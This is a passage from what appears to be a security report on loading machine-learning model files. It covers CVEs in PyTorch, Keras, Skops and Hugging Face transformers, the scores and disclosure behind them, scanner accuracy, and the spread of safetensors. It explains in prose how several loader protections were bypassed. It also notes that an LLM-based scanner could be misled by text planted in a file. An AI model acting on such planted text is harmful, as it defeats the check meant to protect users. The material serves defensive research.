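The same researcher found another weakness, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. It was added to the public databases on 27 January 2026. The restricted loader didn't properly check that certain instructions applied to the right kind of object, or that the amount of data in a file matched the amount declared. A hostile file could therefore corrupt the program's memory, which could lead to arbitrary code execution, according to OSV's entry.

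This second case is harder to explain as a broken promise, because PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible with weights-only loading. If a warning were enough to make harm the user's fault, the maintainers could have called this a known limitation, but they fixed it. TensorFlow's policy treats memory corruption as a vulnerability only when the attack works through a benign model, so the sort of bug that counts as a vulnerability in PyTorch could be an ordinary bug in TensorFlow.

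### The dispute over Keras safe mode

A longer argument about what counts as a promise arose over Keras in 2025. Keras can still read HDF5, the format it used for complete models before the current archive. Gabriele Digregorio, who led the Milan study of frameworks and hubs, noticed that Keras would run code embedded in an HDF5 file even when the user loaded it with safe mode on. The loading function accepted the setting without a warning or error but never passed it to the part of the library that reads HDF5. An attacker didn't need a sophisticated technique, since the old format allowed a Lambda layer to contain any code.

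Keras's maintainers had a reasonable defence, since their documentation limited safe mode to the newer format. In the advisory later published by GitHub, Digregorio conceded that the behaviour was "somehow intentional" but argued that it misled anyone who didn't know how Keras worked internally. Digregorio had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. Digregorio acknowledged that this was a tiny and friendly sample. Still, if specialists misread the documentation, ordinary users probably would too.

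Digregorio first reported the problem to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for projects affiliated with Google. The team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". According to Digregorio and colleagues, the team explained that it had stopped treating safe mode as a security boundary while handling an earlier bypass, because it didn't think the feature was reliable enough. "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection," the team wrote. In a private exchange about one of the Keras reports, it also said that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python, because "models are code". But it made clear that it didn't speak for Keras's maintainers, who might disagree.

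Digregorio had proposed an error message for anyone who combined safe mode with an old HDF5 file. The maintainers went further and extended safe mode to these files, along with the restrictions they had added after the earlier bypass.

Google had declined to fix the behaviour as a security problem, but it then issued a vulnerability record for it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), Google reserved the identifier on 3 September 2025 and published the record on 19 September. The description attributes the flaw to Keras not applying safe mode when it reads the old format, and omits that the documentation had excluded that format. Google scored the flaw 7.3, while the score in GitHub's advisory is 8.7, partly because Google's analyst judged the attack difficult and GitHub's did not.

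These positions conflict less than they appear to. Google's security team doubted, with good reason, that anyone could guarantee safe mode would stop a determined attacker. Keras's maintainers had to decide whether an option called safe mode should silently do nothing, and they could fix that without guaranteeing anything about future attacks. The real failure was in informing users, because Google's view became public in the researchers' paper rather than in Keras's documentation, where a user might see it before loading a file.

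### When the remote-code flag failed

Hugging Face's promise about its remote-code flag is easier to test. If the user leaves the flag off, a stranger's Python code should not run. In 2026, researchers found several cases in which such code ran with the flag off.

The best-known example is CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in the transformers library. Transformers accepted values from a model's configuration file as if they were its own internal settings, and a hostile value could make it fetch and run code from elsewhere on the hub. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it affected only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers with the optional kernels package. The official description covers all versions before 5.3.0, which is too broad if Pluto is right.

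Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, told reporters that organisations had "spent years building policies around the idea" that loading is safe with the flag off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Pluto sells security services, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. Its estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions is a poor measure of how many people were at risk, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. But Perkal's point about reliance is sound, because Hugging Face had told users to treat the flag as the point where they decide whether to trust a stranger's code.

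Hugging Face fixed the flaw quickly. Pluto reported it on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a service that pays for vulnerability reports, but huntr's automated triage wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Pluto then contacted Hugging Face through GitHub, and the company released a fix on 4 March. The new version blocks the dangerous configuration values and requires the remote-code flag for kernels outside an official collection. Hugging Face also lowered the severity score from Pluto's proposed 9.6 to 7.8.

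Telling users took much longer. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, but didn't say that it allowed code to run. The CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, an organisation that relied on CVE alerts had no clear reason to update quickly, though anyone who studied the published code changes could have worked out the attack.

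Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs models that generate images, video and sound, had a related fault. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three CVE records that arose because the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another. If the loader found code that the check had missed, the code ran. In one case, the owner of a repository could change its contents between the two stages, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests. This would rarely work against a particular person, but an attacker with a popular repository could reach some of its many downloaders. In another case, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the check was part of the download step, so the library didn't check models already on the user's disk.

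Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran reported two of the flaws on 19 March, and another researcher reported the rest. Hugging Face released a corrected version on 30 April that performs the check at the point where the library loads the code. The records appeared in May, two with scores of 8.8 and one with a score of 7.5. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) covers another failure, in which a model's configuration could override the user's refusal in one part of transformers.

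The code that runs may also differ from the code the user approved. Zaban and Shani found that in some situations transformers could check one version of a repository and then run code from a newer one. The library prints a warning when this happens but doesn't stop. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the report. Someone who turned on the flag agreed to run code from that repository, and Hugging Face advises users to pin a version. But someone who had just read the code and approved it would reasonably think they had approved the version they read.

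### An accepted flaw with a disputed score

In September 2026, Hugging Face accepted that transformers had a defect but contested its seriousness. The library saved one kind of repository code to disk before asking for consent. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), published on 1 September, listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and included no fix or statement from the company. CERT/CC's revision of 24 September changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and listed version 5.17.0 as the fix. Someone running version 5.10 would have wrongly concluded from the original note that they were safe.

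CISA scored the flaw 7.8, but Hugging Face says it should be 4.3. CISA scored it as giving an attacker full control of the victim's data and software, whereas CERT/CC said the saved code could not run without permission. Hugging Face is right about this mismatch. It also rejects CERT/CC's suggestion that a later, trusted model might run the saved file by mistake. The file's location includes a 40-character identifier for the exact version of the repository it came from, so Hugging Face says two repositories can't share a location. It invited the finder to demonstrate otherwise. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) still had the 7.8 score and the disputed suggestion when OSV last updated it on 28 October.

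Hugging Face never argued that the flaw in Transformers wasn't its fault, and it fixed the flaw within days of the record's publication. Transformers had saved a file that did not run if the user declined. In scikit-learn's case, joblib's loading function can give an attacker control of the whole program, yet its record is disputed. The size of the danger can't explain the difference. Hugging Face had said that it would ask first, whereas scikit-learn's maintainers had said that the file might be dangerous.

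### How far the pattern holds

In most of these cases, people treat the harm as misuse if the documentation warns of the danger and the maker offers no protection against it. They also treat the failure of any protection the maker does offer as a defect.

Hugging Face rejected two other reports, which makes them a useful test of the rule. One came from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that publishes flaws even when makers refuse to fix them. In November 2024, it reported to Hugging Face that the transformers library read files for an older language model, Transformer-XL, in an unsafe way. Hugging Face rejected the report the following month, and the programme published *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) a year later. The notice doesn't include the company's reasons, but a rejection would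 be expected under the rule, since Hugging Face warns users about unsafe model files and recommends safetensors.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) fits less well. It describes a flaw in a tool that converts saved models of a speech system called HuBERT. The tool ran text from the file as Python without checking it properly. Hugging Face closed the report in November 2025, about a month after receiving it. The company may have reasoned that anyone converting a stranger's file already trusts it. But people don't usually expect a conversion tool to run text from the file as a program, and Hugging Face also recommends converting models to people who want to stop using pickle.

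The Keras case shows that documentation doesn't always protect a maker from blame. Keras documented the limits of its safe mode, but the flaw still got an undisputed record because the option's name and behaviour led users to expect something else. PyTorch's memory corruption flaw supports the same conclusion. A warning about the limits of a protection seems to count for much less than a warning about a function that was never meant to be safe.

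A few well-known disputes can't show how CNAs decide in general, and the number of CVE records is a poor measure of a library's safety. Keras's current format and safe mode had no CVE records before Digregorio and colleagues began their research. The flaws already existed, but apparently few people had looked for them.

### Whether it pays to promise nothing

Makers who promise less security look better on a simple count of vulnerability records. Hugging Face received at least six records in 2026 for failures around the remote-code flag, while scikit-learn has one for joblib's unrestricted loading, which is disputed and requires no action from its maintainers. A buyer who compared these counts might choose the riskier way of loading a model. Makers could also be tempted to promise less, as Google's response to the HDF5 report shows. If everyone had accepted that safe mode was never a security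 boundary, the same behaviour would have stopped counting as a vulnerability without any change to the code.

The CVE rules limit a maker's ability to avoid vulnerability records by disclaiming responsibility, but don't eliminate it. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can find a violation of an implicit policy, so a maker can't give an option a reassuring name and then disclaim it entirely. CNAs should also count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, whatever the maker promised. But there is an exception for well-documented and widely known defaults, so a maker can avoid a record by publishing a prominent warning and leaving the default unchanged. A maker that changes the default to address a vulnerability may fare worse, because CNAs should then agree that the vulnerability existed, and the change can produce a record that a less careful maker avoids.

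A maker's promise of safe loading still benefits users even if it sometimes fails. PyTorch users who updated got a repaired loader, whereas scikit-learn users who open a stranger's pickle file face the same danger as in 2020. Buyers can judge a maker better by how quickly it fixes failures and how clearly it announces them than by how many vulnerability records it has.

Even when a maker accepts fault, a CVE record doesn't require anyone to compensate victims, and users still have to install the fix themselves. According to Pluto Security, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads of the transformers library nearly three months after Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4372.

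## Tests of whether the protections work

A user who installs every update and follows the maker's advice still depends on the protection working. Researchers have tested whether it does by attacking the loaders and by running scanners on files with known contents.

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six flaws that let a file run code during loading. All six now have CVE records. With Hugging Face's permission, they then uploaded attack files to its hub to see whether the hub's scanners would catch them.

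### Keras and the code already on the machine

To build a layer, Keras looks up a Python module named in the file's JSON description, and then an object inside that module. The loader used to check very little at this point, so it accepted an ordinary function in place of a layer. The JSON also specifies each layer's input, so an attacker could choose the function's arguments. A file containing no code could therefore make Keras call a function that starts other programs.

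Safe mode didn't prevent this attack because it was designed to block code embedded in Lambda layers, and the attack didn't need any. Google recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-1550. In version 3.9, Keras's maintainers restricted imports to an allowlist of trusted modules, most of them parts of Keras.

The researchers then found a way to attack Keras using only trusted modules. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name, and some of Keras's internal functions are dangerous if an attacker can call them. One can turn off safe mode while a file is loading. The allowlist approved whole modules, including functions that their programmers never expected a model file to call.

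Two CVE records cover this second weakness. CVE-2025-9906 covers turning off safe mode, which leads to arbitrary code execution. CVE-2025-8747 covers using an internal function to download files. A researcher at JFrog independently reported the download problem at about the same time. Keras's maintainers responded by making the loader check the object as well as the module it came from. The loader now accepts only the kinds of objects that Keras is meant to save and load, and it blocks several internal functions by name.

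The third Keras flaw was that safe mode had no effect on the old HDF5 format. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) later described another way past safe mode, a Keras layer that loads a separate TensorFlow SavedModel. TensorFlow's developers tell users to treat that format as arbitrary code. When the researchers reported this privately, Keras's team confirmed the problem, which it already knew about. Users had no public notice at that point, so they couldn't have considered it when deciding whether to trust safe mode.

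### Skops and the misleading list

Skops relies on the user to review its list of untrusted types. Two of the flaws made this list misleading.

In CVE-2025-54412, Skops checked a name built from two fields in the file, one for the module and one for the class. But when it called a function, it ignored the module field and always looked up the class name in Python's `operator` module. An attacker could therefore write anything in the module field. In the researchers' example, the user would see a name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn, while Skops would call a function that can run any other function.

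CVE-2025-54413 involved a third field, which names the part of an already loaded object to fetch, such as one of its methods. Skops checked the fields that gave the object's type but not this one. By fetching parts of parts, an attacker could get from a harmless scikit-learn object to Python's built-in functions, including exec. The list shown to the user might contain only ordinary types, such as Python's type for whole numbers.

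Skops's maintainers fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0. The module field must now name the module Skops uses, the stated type must match the real object, and the list includes the part the file requests. Before the fix, a user could follow scikit-learn's advice exactly, read every entry on the list, and still approve an attack.

The last flaw, CVE-2025-54886, was in a tool that writes documentation pages for models. The tool loads the model first, and if the file wasn't in Skops's own format, the tool silently loaded it with joblib, which offers no protection. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to explicitly allow the use of joblib.

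These results show that attacks were possible with the recommended settings on, but not that anyone had carried one out. The researchers found the flaws by studying source code and reported them privately so that the maintainers could prepare fixes.

### The labels on Hugging Face

The researchers uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the files, each of which opened a command shell, a program that accepts instructions for the operating system. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and with no Lambda layer.

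Hugging Face uses the most severe result from several scanners as a file's final label. The table shows the two outside scanners' verdicts and the label that users saw.

| File | Contents | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Attack | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, Lambda layer calling internal functions | Attack | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
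| Keras, malicious Lambda layer | Attack | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras HDF5, malicious Lambda layer | Attack | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Attack | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Attack | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle, CVE-2025-54886 | Attack | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (two formats) | Harmless | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
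| Keras, no Lambda layer (two formats) | Harmless | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face's other two scanners, the general antivirus program ClamAV and a pickle scanner, found no issue in any file. The pickle scanner relied on file extensions, so it labelled every file "not a pickle", even though one was a pickle.

Hugging Face's policy of showing the most severe scanner result helped with CVE-2025-1550, which only Protect AI detected. Protect AI had added a rule for this kind of attack after the flaw became public, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle an unknown one. JFrog still missed the attack weeks after disclosure. The policy also allowed one scanner's mistake to give a harmless file a bad label. JFrog reported malicious code in Lambda layers that did nothing, and Hugging Face labelled those models "Unsafe".

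The two Skops results are more worrying. Neither outside scanner supported the format, but Protect AI returned "No issue" and JFrog returned "not a model". Hugging Face converted these outputs to "Safe", although no scanner could check for this kind of attack. A label such as "format not supported" would have been accurate and probably easy to add. The omission is especially hard to excuse because Hugging Face itself introduced Skops in 2022, with support for publishing Skops models on its hub.

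Eleven files are too few to establish a detection rate, particularly when researchers chose them to match flaws they had just found. The labels may also have changed since the test. In October 2025, Hugging Face announced an additional scanner, VirusTotal, which was not part of this test.

### Larger tests of scanners

Larger studies have mostly used pickle files. Kellas and colleagues tested several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. These included ModelScan (Protect AI's open-source scanner) and ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors it for a few kinds of suspicious activity. They also tested PyTorch's weights-only loading and counted a refusal to load a harmless model as a false alarm.

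For *Beyond F1* (2026), eBay researchers Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues built 170 artificial files and grouped copies and variants to avoid counting the same case twice. This left 70 malicious and 65 harmless cases, plus 10 damaged files with no correct answer. *DITTO* uses a larger collection of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, drawn partly from the one Kellas and colleagues had used.

The table's first three rows come from Kellas and colleagues, the next three from Lan and colleagues, and the last three from *DITTO*. The rates exclude files for which a tool returned no verdict.

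| Protection | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Files with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | None reported |
| ModelTracer | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 | None reported |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 | None reported |
| ModelScan | 0 of 22 | 0 of 45 | 68 of 135 |
| ModelAudit | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 of 135 |
| Fickling | 0 of 60 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 135 |
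| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 218 of 1,051 |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 18 of 1,051 |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 12 of 1,051 |

Weights-only loading stopped every attack in the first test but also refused more than a third of the harmless models. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, uses a library's source code to work out which functions the library's models should need. It too blocked all 84 attacks, but it refused 51 harmless models. The test used existing malicious files, not new attacks aimed at the loaders, so neither result proves that the loaders can't be bypassed.

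If a hub or user treats a missing verdict as a pass, ModelScan protects them much less than its error rate suggests. In the eBay test, every verdict it returned was correct, but it returned one for only half of the labelled cases and returned none for 48 of the 70 malicious ones. In the *DITTO* test, its error rate implies that it returned a verdict on 83 of the 92 malicious models and marked seven of those safe, so it caught 76.

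Using more scanners doesn't necessarily help. Lan and colleagues evaluated a rule, close to Hugging Face's policy, that counts a file as dangerous if any of their three scanners flags it. The combination caught the same attacks and raised the same false alarms as ModelAudit alone. They caution that some of these alarms are reasonable, because a scanner may correctly report that a file uses a risky feature even if its author used that feature innocently.

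Fickling's results depend heavily on who tested it and how. Its maker, Trail of Bits, reported in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of clean ones. The independent tests above found that it flagged nearly every harmless model. The results differ partly because Fickling has more than one mode. Trail of Bits tested an allowlist designed for machine learning, which it had built from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. Its clean test files also came from Hugging Face, so they probably resembled the files used to build the list. *DITTO* used the default list, which permits only a few built-in Python types. In their 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues used the mode for machine learning models and found that it still blocked 96 of 254 harmless models. Users who install Fickling because of the 99% figure may find that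 it blocks many more harmless models than they expected.

### Warnings on real files

The test collections contain far more malicious files than a user would normally meet. *DITTO* also reports how Hugging Face's pickle scanner labeled 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories. The scanner marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found every one harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a legitimate Python function that attackers also use. Another 685 pickle-based models had no valid scan result, and the researchers found nothing malicious in those either.

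An "unsafe" label can still be correct. These repositories each had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and malicious uploads may rarely become that popular. But a user of popular models would see a caution label on about a third of the scanned files and would have little reason to think that the strongest warning meant an attack.

In 2026, Digregorio and colleagues built a tool that runs a model in a controlled environment and monitors what it does to the computer, such as whether it opens unexpected files or contacts another machine. They used it to load 77,974 Keras and PyTorch files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious.

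That is about three files in every 10,000. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless files in the *DITTO* test. At that rate, a scanner would raise around 3,800 false alarms in this set and at most 23 real ones. The two collections differ, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how a fairly accurate scanner can still produce warnings that people learn to ignore.

The count of 23 also doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, because a malicious file may be on the hub without anyone loading it, or one file may harm many people. The count may be too low as well, since the researchers didn't inspect the files their tool passed and left out nearly 11,000 that needed additional software. They tested only loading, so they would have missed an attack that starts when someone uses the model.

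Even the definition of a malicious file affects the results. The same researchers compared their tool with others on 334 models. Their tool made no errors under their own definition, which excluded 21 files that did things like print a message or fail before causing harm. Earlier researchers had labelled those 21 files malicious, and by their labels the tool missed 21 of 80 malicious files. The newer definition is sensible for judging whether a file damages a computer. But a file that prints a harmless message may be someone's test of whether code will run, and a hub might want to know about it.

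*DITTO*'s own scanner instead gives a language model a summary of what a pickle file would do and asks whether this looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious models and flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones. With a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model, and the researchers report only preliminary tests of this.

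### The safetensors audit

Safetensors avoids much of this difficulty because its files cannot name a function. In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week examining the library that reads and writes the format. The resulting report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. None described a safetensors file running code through the format itself.

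The most notable problem was that the library didn't check for extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could make a file that was valid in two formats, so that two programs would load different models from it. The consultants demonstrated the idea with their own report, which was both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing example files. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data.

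The auditors also found that the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded the original with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could attack anyone who tried to convert it to the safer format. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. The auditors counted the issue as resolved, but the person running the script still had to decide whether the original was safe.

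By the final report in May 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The unresolved finding concerned empty tensors, which the library had to keep accepting because PyTorch and other software produce them. The audit covered one version of the library, and Dahlgren and colleagues warn that its findings are not a complete list of flaws.

Later researchers still regard safetensors as safe. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no dangerous operations in the format, and Siddiq and colleagues wrote in 2026 that its design prevents code execution entirely. That is a fair description of the format, though a program that reads it could still contain a bug. Neither group tested this, and the Milan study and the eBay test both left safetensors out. Confidence in the format rests mainly on its simple design, which is a better reason to trust it than a scanner's label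 but does not amount to repeated testing.

### What a user could have checked

Before the fix, the employee of the small firm could have carefully checked both Hugging Face's label and Skops's list and still loaded one of the two Skops attack files. The label was "Safe", and the list showed a harmless-looking type. The only other check was to read the file's JSON and work out what Skops would do with it, which would have required much the same knowledge as finding the flaw.

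Checking a pickle file is somewhat easier. In the *DITTO* test, PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. A user who gets a warning has to investigate or give up on a model that is probably fine. The newer research tools produce fewer false alarms, but experts have to maintain them. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add support for a new framework to their tool. A hub could do that work once for all its users, few of whom could do it themselves.

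Users can still protect themselves without judging whether the file is safe, by isolating the model or by using safetensors weights with a library they already trust. They can use safetensors weights only if someone has published the model in that format.

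## What people download, and what changed when defaults changed

By 2025, many popular models on Hugging Face were available in safetensors, but often in a repository that also held a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues measured this ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, looking only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month as a rough guide to which models matter in practice. The number of such repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

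In March 2025, about 44.9% of the repositories contained at least one pickle file. Earlier studies had put the share between 41% and 55%, so it probably hadn't changed much. Repositories with pickle files received over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of these downloads went to repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors, and more than 400 million to repositories with pickle alone. Repositories with only safetensors or GGUF, a format designed for running language models efficiently, had far fewer downloads.

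Pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load pickle files, because it counts all downloads of repositories that contain one. The transformers library picks the safetensors file when a repository has both, so many of the 1.7 billion downloads of such repositories probably involved no pickle file. The other 400 million downloads are more worrying, because those repositories had no safer file to choose.

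### Newer models use pickle much less

The most recent figures come from *DITTO*, which covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files, though those averaged about ten each. The most popular pickle file was in an OpenAI repository with 7.2 million monthly downloads.

The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% does not measure a one-year fall in pickle use, because the two studies covered different sets of models. Kellas and colleagues included models of any age, many from a time when pickle was the usual choice, while *DITTO* covers only new ones. The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, whereas *DITTO* checked doubtful files more closely and excluded 580 of 10,125 suspected pickle files, too few to explain the gap.

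The most likely explanation is that publishers of new models have mostly stopped using pickle, but users still rely heavily on older models. If so, the problem will shrink as users move to newer models, but to speed this up, a hub would have to deal with the pickle files it already hosts.

### Who converted the older models

Casey and colleagues studied how older models moved to safetensors. In August 2024, they selected 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and had changed in 2024. They then searched each repository's history to find when someone added a safetensors file.

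They found 418 such additions. The first came six days after the format's release, from someone who also worked on safetensors. In 95.7% of cases, the owner had accepted a file made by Hugging Face's conversion tool. Very few owners had converted a model themselves. Of the repositories that accepted a converted file, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file, which helps explain why so many repositories offer both.

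The tool looks much less successful across all the conversions it proposed. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 proposals and found that owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. For proposals involving Hugging Face's own staff, it was 93%.

Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool, which may be true of some. But many owners never requested the change, and some have probably abandoned their repositories, so a proposal may still be open only because nobody looked at it.

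The study found only 27 proposals with comments from at least two people. Commenters mostly worried about whether the converted file worked properly, and a few reported corrupted files or worse results. One developer wrote that the point of safetensors was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading. Some of safetensors' popularity may therefore come from its speed, which would help security by giving uploaders a reason to switch even if they never think about attacks.

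### How much code comes with models

Custom Python code is a risk whatever format the weights are in. Siddiq and colleagues found that the number of new Hugging Face repositories containing custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. About 64% of all repositories with custom code were for generating text.

They link the busiest months to major model releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 in April. This is a guess based on timing, and Qwen-3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of that month's total. The growth also wasn't steady. In August 2025 the number was down to 1,258, though the researchers still describe this as a surge.

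The study also gives some idea of the work involved in following Hugging Face's advice to read the code first. The researchers collected 128,487 Python files from about 46,000 repositories across five hubs and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. That is an average of one or two files per repository, which is manageable for a programmer. But the user would first have to identify those files, and the researchers needed specialised software to do this.

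These are counts of repositories, and a few of them may account for most of the use. Custom code is included in 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories, but the share of users who encounter it could be much higher or lower. Nobody seems to have measured what share of downloads or loads involves custom code.

### Old versions of the software

People also keep using old versions of the frameworks, and a fix or a safer default reaches only those who update. Digregorio and colleagues studied three weeks of Keras downloads from PyPI, the main site for Python packages, in March 2025. The period began with the release of version 3.9.0, which restricted the modules that a model file could import, and ended just before the next release.

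Keras version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded. Version 2.15.0 was second, with 1.1 million downloads, and version 2.13.1 was third, with 900,000. Both were released in 2023. No other version of Keras 3 had more than 500,000 downloads.

Digregorio and colleagues treat this as a hint of slow adoption, not proof, which seems right. Three weeks is a short time to update, and moving from Keras 2 to Keras 3 can require changes to a program. Automated systems may also install the same old version repeatedly. Still, the figures make it seem unlikely that most users receive a new protection soon after its release.

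### How PyTorch changed its default

PyTorch offered weights-only loading for more than two years before making it the default. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* introduced the option in 2022 to address the security problem in Python's pickle loader. The code change also partly fulfilled an older request in the project's issue tracker. The original allowlist was very short, with basic Python types such as numbers, text and lists, plus PyTorch's own types for tensors and their contents.

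The developers left the option off by default so that existing programs would keep working. The same change added an environment variable that forces weights-only loading everywhere. Both required users to know about the danger and act on it.

From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. The developers switched it in the nightly builds (daily test versions) in November 2024, and the change reached ordinary users in version 2.6 early the next year. *BC-Breaking Change* ("BC" stands for backward compatibility), in which the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained the decision, called the old default "inherently unsafe". It cited a recent incident in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had attacked the training of models on a large cluster, partly by putting code into saved model files.

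That attacker was an insider. A safer default also protects PyTorch users who never download a stranger's model, because saved files pass between colleagues and between machines. The announcement predicted only an incremental improvement in safety.

It divided saved files into three groups:

- Files with plain tensors, the recommended way to share weights, should load as before.
- Files with a complete model object would fail. For these, the announcement told users to set `weights_only=False`, which turns the protection off.
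- Files with other objects, such as NumPy arrays or customised tensors, would load once the user had added the necessary functions and classes to the allowlist.

When the new default broke code that loaded complete models, the official fix was to go back to unrestricted loading. This is understandable, because weights-only loading was never meant to restore complete models. The developers also recommended TorchFix, a tool that finds calls where the programmer hasn't chosen a setting. A programmer who responds by choosing `False` opts out of the new default, perhaps permanently, and may do so only to keep the code working.

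### What stopped working

Kellas and colleagues estimated how many popular models the new default would block. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories in their survey and listed the functions and classes that each file would import. They could do this for 1,426 repositories, of which 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that weights-only loading would reject.

These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in March 2025, at most a fifth of the downloads of all pickle-only repositories. The new default therefore probably caused no trouble for most users of popular pickle models. In the same researchers' test of loaders, weights-only loading blocked a much larger share of harmless models, but those models came from 16 specialised libraries, so the lower figure better reflects what a typical user would experience.

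The 219 repositories used only 36 different rejected functions and classes, and a few from NumPy and transformers accounted for most cases. In principle, PyTorch's maintainers could unblock many models by reviewing those few. The rest came from small libraries such as flair, whose maintainers would have to do the work themselves or persuade PyTorch's maintainers to do it.

Flair's maintainers turned the protection off instead. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users, but don't say how many projects have made them. There doesn't appear to be a published count, and a good one would be hard to produce. Searching public code for `weights_only=False` would also find programs that load only files they have just saved themselves. A careful count would have to separate these from libraries like flair, which make the choice for people loading files from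 strangers.

### A loading function outside the default

The new default applies to `torch.load`, the usual loading function. PyTorch has others, including `torch.export.load`, which opens complete models saved in .pt2 archives. In March 2026, ez-lbz reported to VulDB, a vulnerability database, that this function could still use unrestricted pickle and that users had no way to require safe loading when calling it (ez-lbz, 2026, *Submit #774681*). A setting inside the archive or an error during loading could make PyTorch load the weights with the protection off, so the person who made the file could control whether the protection applied.

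VulDB issued a vulnerability record for PyTorch 2.10.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026), the person who found the flaw told the project early on by proposing a code change, but the project had not responded. An unconfirmed report on Hugging Face, *PyTorch PT2 Archive RCE via weights_only=False (Post-fix Bypass)*, describes the same problem in version 2.12.0. Neither covers version 2.15, which PyTorch (2026) announced in October, so it is unclear whether the current version is affected.

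If the reports are right, poor communication is partly to blame. PyTorch's announcement mentioned only `torch.load`, so the maintainers hadn't strictly promised anything about .pt2 files. But a user who has heard that PyTorch now loads models safely by default is unlikely to ask which function that covers. The environment variable from 2022 should still help, since `torch.export.load` calls `torch.load` internally, according to the Hugging Face report.

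### Transformers and NumPy

Hugging Face's transformers library began saving models as safetensors by default in version 4.35, in November 2023. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the 2023 audit allowed Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI to move towards this default.

NumPy, the library most Python programs use for arrays of numbers, changed its default in 2019. Its files can contain ordinary arrays or pickled Python objects, and after the change its loading function loaded pickled objects only if the programmer explicitly allowed it. The table compares the three defaults.

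| Library | New default | Files it affects | How a programmer opts out |
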